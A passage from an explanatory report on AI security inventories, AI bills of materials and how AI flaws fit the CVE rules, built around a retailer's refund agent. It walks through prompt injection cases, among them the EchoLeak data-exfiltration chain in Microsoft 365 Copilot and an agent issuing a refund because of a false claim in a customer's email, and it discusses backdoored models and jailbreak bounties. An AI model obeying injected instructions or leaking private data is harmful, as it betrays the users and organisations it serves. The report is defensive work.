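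Under the guidance, producers should also issue a new SBOM with every release, include components that arrive inside other components, and state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. The aim is a list complete enough that a company can read about a new flaw, see that the affected component isn't listed, and move on.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) usually won't be a sufficient asset inventory for an AI system. CISA says its SBOM elements apply to AI software but may not be enough for it, and it adds none for AI. If the retailer downloaded a model, it could list the file as a component with a version and a hash. The training data would be harder to list, because CISA defines a dependency as something a component needs in order to operate, and a finished model runs without its training data. The system prompt is plain text, and an SBOM may leave out files that aren't code,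 although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. The document store changes whenever someone edits a policy page, so it doesn't belong to any release. The refund tool's code could be on the list, but no field would show that the agent can use the tool without approval. The account the agent runs under and the permissions on that account are in a different system.

### What the G7 guidance adds

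The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's voluntary guidance of May 2026 on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI covers part of the inventory. It has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | What to check first after news of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself | Its date, to see whether the list is current |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Components, and data flows to outside services |
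| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin and training | Identifier, version, hash and lineage |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Data used during a model's life | Identifier, hash and provenance |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that run the system | Libraries and frameworks |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certificates and known flaws | The link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks and operating figures | Rarely urgent |

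Where the team looks first in the inventory depends on the reported problem. For a flaw in a library, the team checks the infrastructure cluster, much as it would an ordinary SBOM. If researchers report that a public dataset was poisoned, the team looks for the dataset's identifier or hash, then for the models trained on it. If the report concerns a backdoor in a model, the team needs that model's exact version and its lineage, meaning the models it was derived from.

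The G7 group puts lineage in the model description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, rather than giving it a separate element. A supplier might write all of this as one paragraph, and a search may then miss information that a person could find by reading it.

There is also no separate element for system prompts, permissions or an agent's identity. A careful author could mention some of this under data flows or security controls. The group considered an element for a system's autonomy, which it thought could help in judging how much damage a compromise might do. It left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules. The omission matters to the retailer because the refund agent's autonomy makes Finding 2 expensive.

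*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the guidance doesn't work as a minimum because it is explicitly not mandatory and elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. The memo proposes starting from a shorter list of facts that suppliers can usually obtain, with a separate field for lineage.

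### How the two main formats describe a model

CISA names two widely used formats for SBOMs, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can describe models.

Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 of OWASP's CycloneDX a formal standard. It covers software, services and machine-learning models. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a fictional text-to-speech model. The model is a component with a name and version, like any software library. Its list of ancestors includes the older model its developers built it from, and an attached model card describes its design, measured error rate, intended uses and known limitations. The model card also points to the training dataset, which is a separate component, so a program can start from a bad dataset and find every listed model that used it.

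*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, to AI between 2021 and 2024. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, split between a profile for AI models and one for datasets. It put off the more ambitious fields because it wanted a list short enough that companies would fill it in. A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group, for a model that classifies the sentiment of text, lists the model's version, download address, training settings, accuracy score and energy use per query.

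Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX was originally designed for AI agents, and both projects are working to add support for them. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents a release candidate with a new profile for cloud services and lists AI agent security as planned for the next candidate. CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 with features for coding agents. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations tend to choose SPDX for licensing and provenance and CycloneDX for vulnerability management. The retailer should probably use whichever format its existing scanner reads.

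### How complete the records are

A bill of materials format can have fields for information that nobody has recorded. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested this in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The tool builds a bill of materials from each model's public page and scores its completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was below 69.

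Every record had a name and a version, and 73% had a licence. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% contained a safety assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful and the rest were placeholders, so a team that checks only whether a field is present will greatly overestimate what it knows.

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 records. It is hard to believe that every publisher left them out, and Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. Differences between models are more reliable, because the same tool processed them all, and they show that publishers' habits also matter. Limitations appeared in 49% of records where the publisher had linked a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% where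 the publisher had done neither.

Collecting the information while developers build the model may work better than reconstructing it from a web page. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects it from the records of a machine-learning pipeline. In a trial on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate for structured fields and less accurate for text. It would help a company that trains models, but the retailer rents one and depends on what the provider discloses.

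There is much less evidence on how many organisations keep such records. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for the purpose, that at least two open-source projects exist, and that more than one major contractor claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, but they give no adoption figures. They attribute slow progress to suppliers and customers waiting for each other. Suppliers have no agreed minimum to meet, and customers can't easily demand a document that nobody has defined. If governments demanded one immediately, each customer might ask for something different. If experts tried to agree a standard with no customers waiting for it, the work could drag on as an academic exercise.

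They recommend doing both together, and the retailer could take their proposed first step on the demand side now. A contract can require the supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, and to assess promptly whether a new flaw affects them. The supplier does not have to hand over the inventory.

Earlier SBOM rules suggest that how much information a customer gets depends on its leverage. Morgan Lewis notes that US law requires makers of connected medical devices to submit an SBOM, and that the regulator may refuse an application if the SBOM is inadequate. But when the US Commerce Department proposed that carmakers and importers file SBOMs for connected vehicles, companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule let them keep their own records and produce them on request. A retailer that is one of a large AI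 provider's many customers should expect, at best, that the provider will keep such records and produce them on request.

### A hosted model behind a stable name

Providers commonly sell access to a model under two kinds of name. A general name refers to whatever version the provider currently prefers, and a dated name keeps referring to one version until the provider withdraws it. The retailer's developers used the general name, so an inventory that listed only that name would not have shown the provider's update.

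The inventory should list each model's version as well as its name. Developers can request a dated version where one exists, so that the model changes only when they choose. They can also log the version that the provider reports with each answer and sign up for the provider's change notices. If the provider reports no version, the team can send the same set of test emails every day and investigate when the results shift, although answers vary somewhat even when the model hasn't changed.

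CISA recognises the same difficulty with online software in general, which changes so often that an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that suppliers could offer snapshots through an automated interface. Morgan Lewis suggests that companies consider contracts that require vendors to update an AI SBOM when a model changes. Neither measure would tell the retailer everything about a hosted model. The retailer doesn't have the model file, so it can't compute a hash and must record the value as unknown. The provider may also change its filters, its own hidden instructions or the software that runs the model without changing the model's dated name.

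### Descendants of a flawed model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It is much cheaper than training one from scratch, so a popular model soon has many fine-tuned versions. Suppose the retailer's marketing team downloaded an open model, fine-tuned it to sort product reviews and named the result "review-sorter", and a year later researchers found a backdoor in the original model.

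If a marketing team fine-tunes a model and renames it, searching the inventory for the original's name won't find the new version. Searching for the original's hash also fails, because fine-tuning changes the model's internal values and therefore its hash. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware has the same effect. Only a record of ancestry connects the two versions, and it must go back to the original model, since the team may have started from someone else's fine-tuned copy. Derived copies are common even among well-documented models. Erfan and colleagues found that the 269 highest-scoring records included many redistributed or compressed versions of well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

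If nobody recorded the model's ancestry, the team can check the configuration files that came with the model, search download logs, or ask the person who built it. Some of the ancestry may be unrecoverable. Friedman and Leiserson say that lineage is hard to state precisely after heavy retraining or after someone has merged several models. They add that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat lineage and training data as trade secrets, so the information is often missing for the most widely used models. They would still keep the field and have suppliers state that the answer is unknown or withheld. An empty field could mean that the model has no ancestors or that nobody asked, and the team would treat those cases differently.

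Even a complete record of model lineage can identify only the models that may have inherited a backdoor. Further training may have weakened the backdoor or left it intact, so the team has to test each of those models.

### AI services that staff use without approval

All the records so far depend on someone telling the security team that a system exists, and staff may not do so. A support worker might paste angry emails into a free chatbot to draft politer replies, and a developer might connect a script to a model through a personal account. An SBOM doesn't record this kind of use because it lists only the components of a product.

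Security teams can look for staff use of AI services in places they already monitor. Network logs show connections to the addresses of known AI services. Sign-in records show which outside applications staff have allowed to read their mail or files. Expense claims may include subscriptions, and a search of the company's code can turn up AI libraries and access keys. Asking staff also helps, provided they don't expect to be punished for answering. For each service, the team should record who uses it, why, under which account, what company data they enter and whether the service can take actions. A chatbot that only rewrites text is a smaller risk than an assistant with access to a manager's mailbox.

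Network logs still miss much AI use. They usually record that an employee connected to a service but not what the employee typed, and they don't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection. A supplier may also add an AI feature to a product that the retailer approved years ago, and the traffic raises no suspicion because it goes to a familiar address. An SBOM for AI would be useful in that case, because the supplier's new list would include a model that the old one did not.

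### Tools that an agent finds while running

The refund agent has a fixed set of tools, but many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside programs. These programs, called MCP servers, send the agent a list of the tools they offer. Suppose the retailer connects its agent to a delivery company's server to track parcels. A month later, the delivery company adds a tool for redirecting parcels to a new address. The agent reads the updated list at its next session and can now send a customer's order to someone else, while the retailer's inventory still lists only parcel tracking.

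*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains why listing such a server as an installed package is not enough. The server also supplies the names, plain-language descriptions and parameters of its tools, and these affect which tool the agent uses and how. A new description can therefore change the agent's behaviour without any change to the retailer's own software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would record at least each server's name, version, hash, permissions, a signature on its list of tools, and the date of its last audit. If the team also keeps a hash of the tool descriptions, it can at least tell whether they have changed.

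Another approach is to stop the agent from using anything the inventory doesn't list. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a system in which a file for each MCP server declares the general kinds of access the server may have, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent runs, each kind of access must be narrowed to a particular folder or web address before the server can use it. The record is more likely to be accurate because software enforces it. But the record still won't show what the delivery company's server does on the company's own machines, or whether that server passes the request to another agent.

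Some agents are hard to list. Friedman and Leiserson describe agents that are created for one task, act with authority delegated by a person or another agent, and disappear when they finish. A weekly scan would miss them, as it misses short-lived cloud containers. The inventory should therefore record the program that creates the agents and the most access it can give them.

### What was shipped and what an agent can reach

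The parcel tool points to a more general problem with relying on a bill of materials. It describes what a supplier delivered, but the harm an agent can do depends on what the agent can reach. Dutta and Moharir (2026) make this argument at length in *AgentRiskBOM*. They write that a list of dependencies may reveal that an agent includes a web-browsing library, but not whether it can send email to outsiders without approval. Their proposed record refers to existing SBOMs for software and models, and adds the agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps and logs.

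The record was tested on 13 open-source agents and 14 categories of risk. Averaged over the categories that applied, a view like an ordinary SBOM exposed 10.5%, a view like an SBOM for AI exposed 20.9%, and the proposed record exposed 100%. The last figure means little, because the team that designed the record also chose the categories and the fields needed to reveal each one. The two lower figures also depend on the choice of categories, but they are more informative because those formats do omit approval steps and credentials.

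Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to their records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. That would be a useful check before a new version of an agent goes live. But the software only compares two versions of a written record, so if a developer gives the agent a password with more access and doesn't update the record, the software will miss the change.

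Defenders of the reuse view can fairly reply that an SBOM was never the whole inventory, and that organisations already keep permissions in access-management systems. The retailer's payments team surely has a list of the accounts that can issue refunds. That list should remain the authority, because a copy would soon be out of date. But it would show only that an account called "support-service" can pay customers, not that a model operates the account or that the model acts on emails from strangers. The inventory should record those two facts and link to the payments list. The team should also compare the recorded permissions with the account's real ones from time to time, as the two tend to diverge.

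### The retailer's record

For the support agent, a usable record fits in one table. The dates and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Usual source of the field | Finding it helps to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and version | Orchestration library 4.2.0, on the agent's server | Ordinary SBOM | 1 |
| Owners | Support team for the prompt and documents, payments team for the refund tool, developers for the library | Ordinary asset inventory | 1, 2 and 3 |
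| Model name and provider | The provider's general name, not a dated one | SBOM for AI | 3 |
| Model version | First version from launch on 2 March, second version since 21 March | SBOM for AI and the agent's logs | 3 |
| Model hash and lineage | Hash unknown, lineage withheld by the provider | SBOM for AI | None |
| System prompt | Hash on file, no change since launch | Agent-specific addition | 3 |
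| Document store | Only the support team can edit it, no change since launch | Agent-specific addition | 3 |
| Text from outsiders | Customers' emails | Agent-specific addition | 2 |
| Agent's account | Can read the order database and use the refund tool | Access-management system | 1 and 2 |
| Refund tool | Pays at once, with no date check and no approval | Agent-specific addition | 2 and 3 |
| Logs | Each email, the model version that handled it and every tool call | Agent-specific addition | 2 and 3 |

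Finding 1 requires little new information in the inventory. The scanner matches the library's version to the CVE, and the owners field lists who must install the update. The account field also shows that an intruder on this server could probably read orders and issue refunds, which an ordinary SBOM would not show.

In Finding 2, the logs link the payment to the email that prompted it. The inventory also records that the system reads outside text and can use the refund tool, which is why one sentence in the email was enough to trigger the payment. The team can search the inventory for other systems with the same combination and find similar vulnerabilities before customers do.

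The late refunds in Finding 3 began on 21 March, the day the model version changed. The prompt and the documents had not changed since launch, which strongly suggests that the provider's update was the cause. If the support team had also edited the prompt that week, the record would have left two possible causes. The record also would not have alerted anyone to the problem unless someone had arranged for a version change to trigger a retest.

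### What this means for the three views

The asset inventory can build on existing application security practice. CISA, the G7 group, and Friedman and Leiserson all start from the ordinary SBOM, and the searches for unapproved services use logs that security teams already have. But a team with only an ordinary SBOM could trace Finding 1 and would have to guess about the other findings.

The extension view has the best support at this stage. The fields that trace Findings 2 and 3 are mostly additions, and none is unusual. But the standards for agents are still unsettled, and suppliers' records are often almost empty. The retailer needn't wait for either to improve, because its own teams know enough to fill in most of its table.

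Bieringer and colleagues' warnings about secrecy are also justified, since the provider's lineage is missing and will probably remain so. That limits what any inventory can contain, but it doesn't justify a separate one for AI, which would list the vulnerable library in one place and the agent that depends on it in another.

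## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

With an inventory, the security team knows which systems to watch, but not which of their faults are security problems. For ordinary software, the team can usually check whether a fault has a CVE, but many faults in AI systems never get one. Some of these faults let outsiders steal data or money, while others only produce rude or wrong answers. The retailer needs a way to sort them, and the rules for assigning CVEs are a good place to start because they define a vulnerability in some detail.

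### What a CVE requires

Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's agreed scope. The definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This broad wording matters for AI because a developer could call almost any instruction to a model a policy. A separate rule narrows the definition by saying that behaviour should count only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access.

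CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must not accept or refuse a case only because it involves AI. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe this change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", but add that CNAs still have discretion over which cases get a CVE ID.

Two other rules affect AI flaws in particular. CNAs should assign a CVE whether or not a fix exists, so a prompt injection flaw can receive one even though prompt injection has no complete remedy. Bypassing a safeguard that is "inherently imperfect", such as a filter that detects attacks, should not normally count as a vulnerability, but it can if the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw.

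### Three AI flaws under the same rules

If a model-serving library, which loads a model and passes requests to it, runs hidden code when it opens a malicious model file, that is a conventional vulnerability. The library has a name, affected versions and maintainers, and the attacker gains control of a server. If the maintainers run a CNA, they get the first chance to assign the CVE. If the flaw is already public and they decline or don't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the CVE Program decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, has another CNA assign the CVE. A product doesn't get a new CVE for upgrading to the repaired library. Finding 1 went through this process before the retailer heard of it.

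Suppose a company sells an email assistant, and a stranger's message makes it forward the owner's private mail. This meets the definition too, because the product has exposed confidential data. Deciding how many CVEs to assign is harder. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all.

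Products that use a language model without adequate safeguards should each get their own CVE, rather than share one, even though nobody can make such a model reliably separate instructions from data. The developer of the email assistant could have stopped it from sending private mail to strangers, whatever the model's output, so in that sense a secure way to use the model exists. The rules also favour separate identifiers when a CNA is unsure, and CNAs have assigned CVEs to individual products. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one for GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record names the affected versions and the releases that fixed them, as it would for any other bug.

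A CNA would have good reason not to assign a CVE to a jailbreak of a bare model. Suppose someone runs an open model on a home computer and finds a phrase that gets it to explain how to make a poison. The answer may be dangerous, but the user already controlled the model and has gained no access to anyone else's system or data. The model's training to refuse is also arguably an imperfect safeguard of the kind that the rules exclude.

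But the rules don't quite settle the matter. If the model's publisher decides that the jailbreak is a vulnerability, other CNAs should generally agree. A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name. Disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability is common even when no AI is involved. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a supplier didn't at first consider a reported flaw a vulnerability, and the CNA that disagreed eventually published the record itself.

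NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a firmer position. It proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breached security, and whether a CVE for that particular model would help users fix anything. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Its one exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the backdoor is in a specific file that people can identify and stop using. The CVE rules likewise let CNAs treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

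NVIDIA supports its position by comparing models to databases. When an attacker steals data through SQL injection, the database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's query. The comparison helps decide who should act, but it's open to the NCSC's objection that developers can keep commands and data apart in a database but not in a language model. An application may be the best place for a safeguard even if the model is part of the cause. NVIDIA's second question also has less force if a new weakness appears in one version of a model and disappears in the next, because an identifier would then help users of the affected version.

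### The unpublished playbook

The CVE Program's AI Working Group was supposed to provide more specific guidance. It began work in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group had surveyed its members on which AI cases should receive CVEs, with "surprisingly mixed results". That spring, the group planned to review a first draft of its playbook and a CVE Program proposal to add AI tags to records. The draft that reached the CVE Board in October 2025 was for organisations that release products containing AI. The Board had not yet decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

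The playbook does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The CVE Program's other AI work since then has mostly addressed a different problem. Its July 2026 forum dealt with the growing number of flaws that people find with AI (CVE Program, 2026), and its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVEs to flaws they discover in other suppliers' software. Neither establishes when a flaw in an AI system should receive a CVE, so CNAs must still apply the general rules case by case.

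### A weakness type for prompt injection

Work on describing the weakness has progressed further. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427), an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that prevents the model from telling the user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in 2024. It is filed under CWE-77, the general type for command injection.

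CWE-1427 covers less than the everyday term "prompt injection". Under its guidance, another CWE may fit better if the main problem is a jailbreak, a leak of sensitive information into the prompt, or reliance on a third-party source that the developer shouldn't have trusted. The last of these often applies to indirect prompt injection. For this reason, one record from November 2026 has two labels. DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent, read project documents unsafely, and the CNA listed both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data mixed in with trusted data.

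CWE-1427 also covers flaws of very different importance. Another November record concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden system prompt to any logged-in user who asked in the right way. That could help an attacker prepare a worse attack, but the leak is modest on its own and has a score of 5.3 out of 10 in the record. The GitLab flaw, which exposed private issues, has the same label.

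The word "neutralization" in the title of CWE-1427 is slightly misleading. The entry recommends validating input and blocking special markup, which stops some attacks, but an attack written in ordinary English contains nothing to remove. The label is still useful for grouping similar findings, and a company can use it in its own records without a CVE. By mid-November 2026, only 29 CVEs referred to CWE-1427, so searching for the label will miss many relevant flaws.

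### EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection with a CVE is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025 and published its account that June. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything.

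The email contained instructions for Copilot, but the attacker worded them as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter didn't catch them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email. Aim Labs showed that an attacker could make this more likely by covering many likely topics in one long message.

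The injected text contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the model's context and add it to the end of a web address. Copilot was supposed to remove external links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The attacker used that format to insert an image, which the employee's browser tried to load automatically. If the request reached the attacker's server, the stolen information would arrive as part of the address.

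Microsoft's page also allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. But Aim Labs found that Microsoft services on the approved list would fetch an outside address for the browser, and so could pass the request on to the attacker.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers. It said customers didn't need to do anything and reported no evidence that the attack had affected any of them.

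EchoLeak meets the CVE definition because a stranger could obtain an organisation's private data through a named product. If Aim Labs had shown only that a reworded email got past the injection filter, the rule on imperfect safeguards would probably have excluded it. The gap in the link filter was a specific mistake that Microsoft could correct. The attack needed both that gap and the approved sites, and the CVE rules treat conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability. One could still argue for two CVEs, since the rules also favour separate identifiers for flaws that someone can fix independently.

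The case also shows that a CVE is of limited use for a hosted service. The rules provide a tag for records that cover only such services, but customers have no version to check or patch to install. The record mainly gives them a reason to ask what the assistant could read and whether their logs show anything suspicious.

### What counts of AI CVEs measure

Cases like EchoLeak make up a small part of the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and classified around 1.57% as relevant to AI. Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain made up 1.05% of the total (roughly 1,340 CVEs), and adversarial AI flaws, which involve attacks on how a model learns or behaves, made up 0.52% (roughly 670).

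Maugeri used a system of several AI agents to sort the records. One part proposed a category (not AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI) and another criticised the proposal. The system then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It can sort far more records than a person could read, but the result depends on what each CNA wrote. If a CNA writes that "crafted input" exposes data and doesn't mention a model, a classifier may be unable to recognise a prompt injection. Maugeri recommends using fuller sources in future, such as the advisories that records link to.

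The two-to-one ratio is consistent with the Working Group's view that most issues arise in applications rather than models, but it can't prove it. A flaw enters the CVE list only if someone finds it, makes it public and persuades a CNA that it qualifies. Security researchers have done this for libraries for decades, but a company that discovers a prompt injection in its own support agent will usually fix what it can and say nothing. Most jailbreaks don't meet the definition, so few would appear even if everyone reported them. The 0.52% is therefore a share of published records, and is a poor measure of how common adversarial flaws are in the systems that companies run.

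Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues reached a much larger number in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from Trend Micro's AI security business. They counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 and put the AI share of all CVEs at 4.42% in 2025. Their yearly figures for the five years that Maugeri studied come to about 3.3%, still twice Maugeri's share.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each count included. Girnus and colleagues searched for keywords and then had a language model check the matches. They included graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and their drivers. This category accounts for 3,127 of their CVEs, or just over half, and 2,959 remain without it. A flaw in a graphics driver can endanger a server that runs AI, but also a computer used for games. Trend Micro sells protection against these threats, which is a reason to look closely at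 a broad definition, although the report includes its categories and yearly totals.

Vendors' counts vary widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) used such a narrow definition that it found only four AI vulnerabilities in 2024 and 13 in 2025 up to the time of writing. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* describes tracking more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 types of product. A security manager who quotes any of these figures should say what it includes.

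Girnus and colleagues had weakness types for only 664 of the AI-related CVEs in the larger count, about one in nine. The most common type was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, followed by code injection and unsafe loading of saved data. All ten of the most common types predate language models. The ranking probably understates prompt injection, because so few CVEs had a recorded type and CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, was new. Even so, an existing programme that covers AI products should find many of their published flaws with the tools it already has.

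### Where AI companies draw the line

A company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, has to separate security bugs from harmful content more sharply than the CVE rules do, because payment depends on the distinction. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all separate the two, but they draw the line in slightly different places. The terms below are from 2023 to 2026, and companies revise them often.

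| Company | What its security rules cover | How it handles jailbreaks and harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that affects someone other than the attacker, as well as conventional flaws | Its Copilot bounty excludes attacks that affect only the attacker |
| Google | Prompt injection that leaks data or causes unauthorised actions, under its AI bounty of October 2025 | Users report content through the product, without a bounty |
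| OpenAI | Conventional flaws, under its security bounty of 2023 | A separate safety bounty, opened in March 2026, pays for hijacked agents but not ordinary jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Conventional flaws in its products and systems | Separate safety bounties have paid for jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests |

The main test is whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker. If a stranger's web page gets someone's assistant to send out private files, Microsoft and Google treat it as a security problem. OpenAI also pays for reports of serious cases, but under its safety bounty. If users trick a chatbot into insulting them, none of the four companies treats it as a security bug.

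OpenAI said in 2023 that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because they are rarely separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Google has similarly argued that harmful content calls for long-term work on patterns across many reports. Both points are reasonable, but a bounty's scope also limits what the company has to pay, so it isn't a neutral definition of a vulnerability.

Companies can reward research on jailbreaks without calling them security bugs. In May 2025 Anthropic offered a safety bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would work across many dangerous questions, against safeguards it was testing. OpenAI has run similar invitation-only programmes for biological risks. These programmes set a clear goal and a limited range of topics, so their reports are easier to judge than those from a general invitation to make the model misbehave.

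The main consequence for the retailer is that an outside company may reject a report that still matters to the retailer. The model's provider could reasonably say that Finding 2 is the retailer's fault, but the retailer would still have lost the money.

### A database for flaws without an attacker

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts many of the flaws that CVE excludes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open database that gives each contributed entry an identifier. AVID records general weaknesses as vulnerabilities and concrete examples as reports, and one vulnerability can have several reports.

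AVID sorts problems into the domains of security, ethics and performance. Security includes stolen models and poisoned data, ethics includes bias and toxic output, and performance includes inaccuracy and data that changes over time. A second scheme records the development stage at which each problem arises. In one 2025 report, a model that classifies the sentiment of text gave different results for the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" depending on the country that followed. Nobody attacked the model, and a CNA probably wouldn't assign a CVE, but a company that used it to sort film reviews would want to know about the problem.

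AVID's categories are more useful to the retailer than its entries. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. A scanner that checked the retailer's models against so few entries would rarely find a match. But the categories show that one database can record security flaws, unfair treatment and plain errors as separate kinds of problem.

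Without a common identifier, every researcher may describe the same poisoning attack differently. Zafran points out that this makes it harder for defenders to write detection rules and set deadlines for repair. A company can avoid some of this confusion internally by giving every finding its own number and, where one fits, a weakness type.

### Three routes for new findings

The retailer can use similar categories to decide who handles a new finding. Whoever receives the report asks the questions in the table from top to bottom and stops at the first yes.

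| Question | Route | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone use this flaw to get data, money, access or an action that the system's rules deny them, or to stop others from using the system? | Security | Security team |
| If not, did the system produce content, or treat someone in a way, that the law or company policy forbids? | Safety or policy | Legal, policy or trust-and-safety staff |
| If not, did the system do its permitted job wrongly? | Reliability | The team that owns the system |

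The security question comes first because getting it wrong tends to do the most harm. For example, a strange chatbot reply may look like a quality problem until someone notices that it contains another customer's address. The question leaves out whether the flaw has a CVE, whether anyone can fix it and whether the faulty part is a model, because those facts matter later but don't change who should look at the finding first.

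Finding 1 goes down the security route, and its CVE gives the team a ready-made description of the problem.

Finding 2 also goes to the security team, because a customer used a false claim to get money that the refund policy denied. CWE-1427 fits it well, since the text came directly from the agent's user. It's less clear whether it could have a CVE. The public can reach the agent by email, and hosted services can receive CVEs, but a CNA shouldn't assign one unless the flaw is public or someone expects to publish it. The retailer doesn't plan to publish it, and no other company runs this agent, so an internal ticket is enough.

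Finding 3 goes down the reliability route, with the support team leading, because the evidence so far suggests that the model performed badly after an update. The late refunds also paid people money that the policy denied them, which could suggest that the first question applies, but these customers gave their true delivery dates and had no reason to know that the agent was making a mistake. The security team should get a copy of the finding. If the mistake becomes known and people start exploiting it to claim old refunds, the finding should move to the security route.

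The safety or policy route has no cases yet. A customer getting the agent to write an offensive poem about the retailer, without obtaining data or money, would belong there. So would evidence that the agent refuses valid refunds more often when customers write in poor English. The refund case involves no attacker, but it could harm far more people than the poem and might break the law.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one finding. The CVE test, which treats two flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently, works well here. Every wording of the refund trick belongs in one ticket. Findings 2 and 3 should stay separate, even though a date check in the refund tool might stop both, because going back to the earlier model version would probably end the late refunds but wouldn't stop a customer from inventing a manager's approval. The team can link the two tickets so that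 whoever works on the refund tool sees both.

The three routes should lead to one shared list of findings. If each team kept its own list, the support team might close Finding 3 after the provider's next update without knowing that the security team was investigating the same refund tool.

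## How to test a system whose answers vary

The shared list records what has already gone wrong with the support agent. The retailer has to run tests to learn whether those flaws remain and what else could go wrong. Ordinary application security tests are enough for the orchestration library in Finding 1. But the refunds in Findings 2 and 3 depend on how a model responds to an email, and its response to the same email may vary from one run to the next.

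### What conventional tests find

The security team should start with the tests it already runs.

| Test | What it could find in the support agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency scan | The orchestration library's CVE (Finding 1) | Flaws without a CVE, and everything inside the hosted model |
| Static code scan | A password in the source code, or code that runs the model's output as a database command | What the model will actually write |
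| Configuration scan | Agent logs that anyone on the internet can read | Settings that match an unsafe plan |
| Access-control test | An agent account that can read staff records or refund more than a customer paid | Harmful use of access that the agent needs for its job |
| Penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) | A route from the vulnerable library to the refund tool | Attacks that the testers didn't think of or had no time to try |

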